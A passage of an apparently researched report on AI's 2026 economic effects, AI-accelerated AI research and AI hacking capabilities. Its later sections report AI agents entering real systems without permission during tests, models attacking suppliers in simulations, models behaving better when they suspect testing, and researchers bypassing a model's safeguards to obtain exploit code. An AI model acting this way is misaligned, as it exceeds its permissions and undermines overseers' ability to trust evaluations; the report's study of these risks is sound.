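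Brynjolfsson's argument uses the "J-curve", in which productivity falls while companies pay people to work out how to use a technology and rises once they have learned. Furman told Yicai that some firms were in the falling part, most had hardly started, and perhaps 10% had found large gains. The J-curve is plausible, but it makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because they could precede a boom or reflect a disappointing technology. Executives' impressions can't settle which it is, since Baslandze and colleagues find that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive.

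Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Over ten years, output per hour would grow 16% at the first rate, 28% at the second and 159% at the third. A couple of years of data may not be enough to distinguish 1.5% growth from 2.5%, but it should be enough to rule out 10%. Growth so far has been nowhere near 10%.

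### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Studies of young workers are more worrying, but their findings are mixed. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, Chandar and Chen, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though total headcount had not discernibly fallen. A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

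The French findings are plausible because hiring can fall sharply while headcount barely changes. If a company with 100 employees normally loses ten a year and hires ten, but then hires only eight, its hiring falls by 20% and its headcount by just 2%. The Canadian result is harder to reconcile with the other findings. All three studies compare jobs that are more exposed to AI with jobs that are less exposed, so anything else that hit the exposed jobs harder, such as a slump in technology companies, could look like an effect of AI. If hiring falls everywhere, a general slowdown explains at least part of the drop. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had some effect on people early in their careers, but that its effect on the labor market as a whole is small and mixed.

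In his lecture, Narayanan gave a reason to expect few job losses overall. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. Writing code was about a third of the work. If AI makes that third ten times faster and nothing else changes, the whole job takes 2/3 + 1/30, or 70%, of the time it used to, so an engineer becomes about 1.4 times as productive. Even if writing code took no time, this would rise only to 1.5. Cheaper software also increases demand, and Narayanan notes that the employment of radiologists has grown despite a famous prediction that AI would soon replace them.

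That is a good argument about the total number of jobs, but a profession could keep growing for years while it stops training beginners, who often learn by doing the tasks that AI now does. Furman has the same worry about how young economists will be trained.

### The possible break in the pattern

Narayanan said in Seoul that the "normal technology" framework applies "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and he named recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, as a possible cause. He takes this possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it". Recursive self-improvement can mean a program that tries thousands of small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work, which researchers have had for years. It can also mean AI replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI.

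He also thinks self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are four separate things, and that reaching one doesn't mean reaching the others. A laboratory that automated its own research would still have to wait years for clinical trials of a new drug. The AI Futures Project answers such arguments by saying that a sufficiently capable AI would help remove these obstacles. Either way, it matters a great deal whether AI research is becoming automated, and by the end of 2026 there were three quite different kinds of evidence about that.

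### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Narayanan, ran the first test as part of CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy tasks. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors to find an answer and write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

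They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering without human help, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the research team, since nine of the 11 members who answered beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents lacked judgment. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again, and left more than half of the model budget unspent. A second run of one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

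This design can show whether an agent can carry a research project from question to answer on its own, which most tests can't. But two papers is a small sample, and no human researcher was given the same six days for comparison. The graders were coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, since both papers broke the conference's page limit. A bigger problem is that companies have released stronger models since the test. The team also couldn't test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

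### A laboratory moving twice as fast

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

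The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

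METR's staff guessed, very tentatively, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

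Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. The study also covers only one company and mostly tasks with clear answers. It can show that progress of that kind has sped up, but it provides much weaker evidence about why, and weaker still about whether the acceleration will continue.

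The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less cautious. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he puts events several months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario and thinks that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI research is fully automated. He concedes that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. If the pace of progress doubled and then stayed constant, ten years of progress would take five, which is fast but far slower than the scenario's year of progress every week. Reaching that pace would require each speed-up to produce further speed-ups, and one uncertain measurement can't show whether that will happen.

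### Why both results can be true

An agent that fails at open-ended research can still make a laboratory much faster. Suppose engineering takes up 60% of the effort in AI research, and AI makes that part five times faster while people still choose every question and judge every result. The same work then takes 0.4 + 0.6/5, or 52%, of the time, so research goes about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate. However fast the engineering gets, research can't go more than 2.5 times as fast until AI also helps with the other 40%.

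The real limit is probably looser, because running many experiments can partly make up for poor judgment. A researcher who can try 100 ideas in a week doesn't need to be as good at picking the best one. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily improving a score.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 make that uncertainty more important. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and put the proof into a form that a computer can check. In November Khanna, Putterman and Song published a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and credited AI with the main ideas. Narayanan had said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the eureka moments of human science, with possible exceptions in narrow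 areas. These results are hard to dismiss as exceptions because experts had worked on the problems for decades.

The proofs show that AI can have important new ideas when someone has stated the problem precisely and a wrong answer is easy to catch. They don't show whether it can tell which problems are worth solving, or how often it fails, since people mostly hear about the successes. Much of AI research lies between such a proof and the questions in the CRUX study. Researchers can easily measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but not whether a model has become more trustworthy, so AI may speed up capability work more than safety work.

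### What counts for and against gradual change

Most of the economic evidence fits both views. The "AI 2027" writers had agreed in a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would remain a normal technology until about the time strong AGI arrived. Both sides should therefore have expected the shallow adoption, small productivity gains and job losses confined to young workers seen by 2026. Narayanan said that the evidence so far was very consistent with his framework, which is fair, but the same evidence doesn't count for much against his opponents' view.

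The slow improvement in reliability and the CRUX rejections favor gradual change more clearly, because they suggest that people will have to supervise AI's work for some time. The spread of AI into critical infrastructure counts against it, at least where Narayanan and Kapoor expected safety concerns to slow adoption. METR's result is the most serious challenge, because they said their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI came to improve itself, and this is the best evidence yet that AI has started to help improve itself. The result doesn't strictly contradict them, since they always allowed for fast progress in the laboratory.

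### A revised position from the same researchers

Five days after METR published its assessment, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan announced a nonprofit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They want many defenses against AI's risks, not only alignment, and say that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central".

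They distinguish themselves from two groups. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and they say it includes many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics. The second wants to protect existing professions and institutions from AI. This second group tends to accept without further discussion that clinical trials will delay AI's new medicines, while STABL asks whether the trials could safely go faster.

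The standard has hardly changed. Policy is still good enough if institutions can withstand AI's harms and spread its benefits. The founders now say more explicitly that institutions need serious reform to do this, which makes the standard somewhat harder to meet. They also give self-improvement much more attention. Measuring it is first on their research agenda, and they plan to repeat the CRUX tests regularly with better models as an early warning. But none of their four founding theses covers what governments should do if the warning comes, and the 2025 essay had much the same gap.

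### Governments try to speed up diffusion

Some governments have adopted part of this standard, though not necessarily because of Narayanan and Kapoor. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan identified slow adoption in large, established organizations as a main obstacle to AI's benefits. It proposed places where companies could test AI under looser rules, training for workers, and access to language models for federal employees whose work could benefit. It also asked agencies to develop standards for AI in fields such as health care and to measure how much AI raises productivity there, which Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably welcome. The plan emphasized removing rules much more than adding the ones Narayanan and Kapoor want, such as mandatory reporting of AI failures.

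India made diffusion the theme of the AI Impact Summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. The meeting was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park, where governments had talked mostly about safety. Participating countries endorsed a declaration that included a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI. India was already renting out more than 38,000 AI processors to local developers and researchers for less than a dollar an hour. The low price helps people who otherwise couldn't afford to build AI systems, but it doesn't solve other problems that slow adoption, such as reorganizing a hospital's work or making unreliable agents reliable.

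Several leading AI companies also promised at the summit to share anonymous data on how people use their models. This may be more useful than the charter, because current surveys can barely distinguish a nurse who opens a chatbot once a month from one who relies on it for every patient. A chatbot failure would cause much bigger problems for the second nurse.

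## 2025–2026: Building defenses as AI learns to hack

Shallow adoption gives institutions time to adjust to AI, but it also means many aren't yet using AI to protect themselves. Buterin's standard requires defenses to reach the people who need them before the means of attack spread, while Narayanan and Kapoor's requires institutions to limit the damage and recover quickly. Software is the easiest place to check either standard, because several organizations publish counts of the flaws AI finds and the flaws people fix.

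### A contest to repair software

In 2023 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build programs that find and repair security flaws without human help. The organizers took real open-source projects written in C and Java and planted flaws in them. Programs scored points for proving a flaw was real, by producing an input that triggered it, and for repairs that worked.

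Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Together their programs found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* from ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, which helped run the contest. DARPA reported that the programs found 86% of the flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, and repaired 68%, up from 25%. Those percentages are based on 63 planted flaws. The slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* use a total of 70, which gives 77% found and 61% repaired.

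A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. A task could be as small as proving that one flaw existed, and several teams could succeed at the same one, so the cost per repaired flaw was much higher. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them repaired. Companies sometimes pay outsiders far more than that just to report a flaw.

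The programs also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They wrote fixes for 11, all in Java software, but for none of the six in C, the language of most operating systems. *SoK* (2026), a technical analysis of the contest, credits the teams with advances but also describes remaining limitations. After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to work on important real-world software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in it, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

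The contest is a nearly ideal example of Buterin's program. A government paid for defensive tools, and the finalists agreed to publish them so that anyone could run them. But the contest went only as far as writing a good repair. In practice, someone still has to accept the repair into the official version of the software, and then users have to install it.

### Money for defenses

Entrepreneur First, which helps people found startups and invests in them, began a program called def/acc in 2024 for founders working on defensive technology. Startups can move quickly, but they need customers, so this approach suits security tools for banks better than clean air for schools. It doesn't solve the problem Nielsen raised about defenses that mostly protect people who don't pay for them.

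In August 2025 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published The Launch Sequence, a collection of proposals for projects that the market would neglect. One proposal, the Great Refactor, is to spend $100 million using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of important open-source code by 2030 in Rust, a language that prevents most mistakes in how a program handles memory. Another is to gather the data that AI needs to spot new pathogens in genetic samples, which is close to the early warning equipment that Buterin wants.

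The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, made by far the largest promise. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", but it didn't announce how it would divide the money or when it would spend it. Buterin had estimated that many useful measures against pandemics would cost $5 billion, a fifth of that sum. However, the foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, so this money for defense depends on the success of a company whose models also make attacks easier.

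### Screening orders for DNA

One of the cheapest defenses in biology is to screen DNA orders before filling them. Laboratories usually buy long pieces of DNA from specialized suppliers, which can compare each order with the genes of dangerous viruses and toxins and check who the customer is.

The rules for this are weak. A 2024 White House framework required researchers who spend federal money to buy only from suppliers that screen. It never applied to purchases with private money. It covered sequences of at least 200 genetic letters and was due to cover those of 50 or more from October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, which left suppliers unsure what they had to do. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, but they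 will not bind anyone unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt them.

Many suppliers screen orders voluntarily. Members of the main industry group say they account for about 80% of the market. An attacker who knew which suppliers don't screen could order from one of them and avoid screening entirely. If attackers instead chose suppliers at random, and members caught 97% of the dangerous orders they received, members would stop about 78% of all dangerous orders (0.8 × 0.97). Suppliers that screen also make mistakes. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus.

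AI can also make dangerous genes harder to recognize. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that it had used AI to redesign dozens of harmful proteins on a computer, and that screening programs missed many of the new versions. The team privately warned the programs' makers and helped them write fixes. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

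This went well partly because only a handful of companies had to update their software, which makes screening much easier to keep current than the computers of several thousand hospitals. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan still listed better screening among the things governments should do. A government that can't improve screening will probably struggle with the harder parts of either standard.

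### A model for defenders only

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could secure their own software first. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free use of its models.

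Project Glasswing was a deliberate attempt to create an adaptation buffer, but nobody knew how long it would last. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A week later, nine weeks after announcing the project, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to the general public, with safeguards meant to stop customers from using it to hack.

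Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the newer model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

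Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. When the model finds a possible flaw, an outside security firm may reproduce it, judge how serious it is and write a report for the project's maintainers. But by November, Anthropic had sent about 63% of its reports to maintainers without that check, sometimes because they had asked for the raw findings. The maintainers then have to write and publish a fix.

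Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the results as of May, and Anthropic (2026) gives them for November.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repairs that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, and maintainers fixed about 23. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

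The situation is somewhat better than the figures suggest, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone and some of the unchecked reports may be false alarms. Many reports were also too recent for anyone to have acted on them, since maintainers usually get 90 days. But the recent reports can't explain most of the gap. By November, every report in the May total was more than five months old, and even if all 629 repairs were for those first 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them.

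An even larger backlog was still awaiting review. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376. They confirmed 94% of those as real, so false findings don't explain the delay. Earlier in the year, the security company VulnCheck criticized Anthropic for reporting less than 10% of its findings, and noted that maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before hearing from Anthropic. Holding back thousands of findings is risky because an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws. But reporting them all at once would have overwhelmed the maintainers, some of whom had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

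Companies repaired flaws in their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses in the spring, customers used it with a public Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had repaired by November. Anthropic says this is because the businesses were fixing their own software, while most open-source repairs depend on volunteers.

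### When better tools help the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, in which better tools eventually favor the defender, assumes that defenders repair everything they find. The experience of 2026 suggests a small change to it. Suppose the defender repairs only a share *f* of the flaws it finds. The attacker's expected number of usable flaws is then

*S* = *A* × (1 − *f* × *D*/*N*)

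If an attacker and a defender each independently find 90 of 100 flaws, and the defender repairs all the flaws it finds, the attacker has 9 left to use. If the defender repairs only 12% of what it finds, the attacker has about 80.

The change also affects when better tools start to help the defender. If both sides find the same share *x* of the flaws, *S* equals *N* × (*x* − *f* × *x*²), which grows until *x* reaches 1/(2*f*). When *f* is below one half, that point is above 100%, so every improvement in the tools helps the attacker. Buterin's expectation that better flaw-finding tools will favor defenders therefore depends on people repairing more than half of what the tools find before attackers can use it. Mozilla seems to be well above half, but open-source maintainers as a group were far below it in 2026, at least for the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

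This is also the best argument for something like the Great Refactor. Most flaws on Anthropic's public list are mistakes in handling memory, and rewriting a program in Rust would remove most of these without anyone having to find them. The rewritten program could still contain other flaws, and someone would still have to install it.

### How large was the jump?

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger to promote its model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found that whether they were right depends on the skill. On about fifteen tests, mostly of exploiting known flaws, Mythos Preview was around seven months (plausibly 3 to 13) ahead of the earlier trend.

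The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Disclosures of serious flaws by 21 well-known organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing's partners had also received a lot of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with an equal budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program on which its maintainers had already used several AI tools.

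Epoch AI's result is less encouraging for defenders than it may sound. Attackers need a working exploit, while maintainers can fix a flaw without one, although an exploit helps prove that the flaw is real. If the new models improved most at exploiting flaws, they improved most at the skill attackers depend on, which made it more valuable for defenders to have the models first.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. It builds simulated company networks, gives a model a foothold in one, and measures how far the model gets by itself. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of these networks, a small and weakly defended one called The Last Ones. AISI reports that a newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on that network and 3 of 10 on a second, Cooling Tower.

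AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The earlier networks had contained a deliberate path for the model to find. Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices for defense and had no such path, as AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

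| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the network to last much longer. AISI agreed with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. According to OpenAI, a model can earn that rating if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

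The conditions of the test favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests, so a member of the public couldn't get the same results just by asking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. Twelve successes on one network also don't show how often the model would succeed on others.

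The lack of a security team matters most for judging who is in danger. A bank with staff on duty all night might notice an intruder during the 15 hours a typical run took. Many schools and small hospitals have nobody watching for intruders, and most are probably less secure than Zero Energy in other ways too.

### Agents that attacked real systems

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. They mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was one of these incidents.

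Critics can cite these incidents against Narayanan and Kapoor, who call catastrophic misalignment speculative because the true risk may be zero and research could show this. The agents pursued a narrow goal through systems they had no permission to enter, which looks like a small version of the paperclip maker. Anthropic concluded in September that its models had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. When AISI replayed one incident from its own tests, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person.

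The incidents also count against the idea that controlling AI without aligning it isn't particularly hard. The companies knew the models they were testing could hack, and still connected some of them to the internet by mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to withhold power from dangerous systems until they have proved reliable. If four of the world's best-funded laboratories failed at this within a few months, an ordinary company running hundreds of agents will probably do no better.

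Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably reply that they never denied AI would misbehave, and that they call misalignment speculative only when it means misalignment that leads to catastrophe. The testers had told these models to hack something, often with the safeguards off. Nobody has shown that the agents sought lasting power, and people found out and stopped them. The failures also had familiar causes, such as bad settings and exposed passwords, which better control would have prevented. On this view, the summer of 2026 shows that companies need to spend more on the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

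The incidents make it less plausible that good behavior comes automatically with capability, though they are not evidence of a planned takeover. The trend differs between developers. AI Security Institute (AISI) researchers reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behavior may not carry over to real work.

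### Whether defenders gained more

For most of 2026, AI did not cause the feared wave of successful attacks. Software makers released fixes at record rates, and as of September officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), pointed out that Linux maintainers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. He still expected an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

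Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) describes how the attackers combined security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They exploited only weaknesses experts already knew about, and the NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The current tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though future ones may not be.

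That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that most defense should happen outside the model. Multi-factor logins and prompt software updates would have helped much more than refusals by the most advanced models, which attackers could have avoided by using cheap open ones. But many organizations had known about these measures for years without adopting them, so the attackers could still rely on old flaws.

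Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, gave a reason to expect AI to help attackers more than defenders for a while. An attacker's AI can tell whether a break-in worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI has no such clear signal and has to change systems that people are using. A hospital's AI, for example, could install a repair that shuts down the pharmacy's computers, causing the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to approve the riskier changes, which slows defense. Chismon called making autonomous defense safe an unsolved problem, though the NCSC was working on it for its Cyber Shield program.

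His argument applies more to running software than to writing it. Mozilla can test a repair on a spare copy of Firefox before releasing it, and those tests give its AI the clear signal that Chismon says defenders lack. This difference probably explains much of the pattern in 2026. Large software makers found and repaired flaws faster than attackers learned to use them, so AI has helped defense more than offense for them. AI has probably helped attackers more against organizations that run other people's software, because those organizations' old weaknesses became easier to find while their repairs got little faster. After Zero Energy, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organizations that the risk had changed for all of them.

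Some defenses also need to be replaced, which takes longer than repairing them. One example is the cryptography in which AI companies found weaknesses late in the year.

### The organizations that were missed

Anthropic acknowledged that power, water and healthcare were not well represented among Glasswing's first partners. In June it added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including some in those industries. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best available tools. The 200 or so partners were at most 0.1% of that number. That share somewhat understates their reach, because many partners make software that others use. A repair by one of them can protect millions of people, but only after users such as hospitals install it.

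OpenAI had a similar program, Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August the company gave approved defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refused fewer security requests, because ordinary safeguards had been hindering their work. Checking who receives such a model is sensible, but it favors organizations that have a security team to apply. A rural clinic or a school district usually has no one who could use the model.

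Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient. They want public money for AI-assisted security tests in schools, hospitals and other poorly defended places, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. In 2024, ARPA-H announced a program to spend more than $50 million on tools that help hospitals test and install software fixes safely. The program addresses the right problem, because a hospital can't risk an update that stops an infusion pump, but its budget is about half of what Anthropic offered for Glasswing alone.

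Volunteer maintainers have a different problem. They receive more AI-generated bug reports than they can handle, including many poor ones from strangers. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks to fix on average. Anthropic has started working with Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source security, to help maintainers sort their reports. Paying maintainers to write and test fixes would probably do more for defense now than finding another ten thousand flaws.

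None of the published counts can show whether Buterin's standard has been met, because Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed when the maintainer publishes a repair and doesn't know how many people have installed it. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. The slow repairs in open-source software suggest that hospitals often can't install a fix within those months because nobody has written one yet.

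Meanwhile, the operators of critical infrastructure are adding AI to the systems they must defend. Pendleton and colleagues compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and created security problems they still have. An AI error in a water system could leave a city without water, whereas one at a bank may just send a customer a needless fraud warning. AI also needs electricity, water and communications, so a failure in one could disable the AI that helps manage another.

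Pendleton and colleagues think companies should add safeguards now, before they build AI so deeply into these systems that changing course becomes impractical. They also warn that as AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. A utility that uses AI to run its pumps can still recover from an attack by having staff run them by hand, but only if it keeps those people and lets them practice.

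## 2026: Restricting releases while open models trail by months

Hospitals and utilities strengthen their defenses slowly, so a government that fears AI-assisted attacks may try to slow the spread of AI models instead. The Trump administration had long rejected licensing AI, but by the end of summer 2026 it was influencing when American companies released their best closed models. It had decided to leave open-weight models alone.

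### An order, a recall and a framework

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Trump specified that the arrangement does not authorize mandatory licensing.

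Much of the order is about defense. Agencies had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. They also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The order provided no new money for this, though officials were to check whether existing grant programs had any to spare.

The administration soon went much further. On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was on general sale, while only a few vetted security partners had Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, as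 it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

The government was reacting to a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that weaker models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, Fable adds little risk by the marginal-risk test, because anyone could already download Kimi K2.7. But Anthropic is describing its own product, and the government did not publish the directive, so outsiders can't compare Anthropic's account with the official reasons.

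The recall lasted 19 days. It also took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it to find and fix flaws, until the government let a group of American organizations use it again on June 26. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

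Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing system, "arbitrary" and applied after the fact. Anthropic doesn't dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants Congress to create a transparent process for this based on technical facts.

OpenAI came under similar pressure. On June 26 it confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August officials finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered, but they did not plan to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. That seems right, because a company that has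 watched a rival lose its best product will probably cooperate even if it is not formally required to.

### The ban that did not happen

Some officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models since 2025. They considered a trade blacklist, a public warning from the National Security Agency, and an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who didn't want to stifle innovation blocked all three plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Some of those colleagues later left the White House.

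On July 16, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Senior officials then spent weeks discussing sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of Chinese open models, according to New York Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. They worried about hacking, hidden backdoors and the loss of America's lead.

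Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, or training its own model on Fable's outputs. Fable had been on sale for only about 18 days in total when K3 appeared, so Moonshot would have had to do so quickly.

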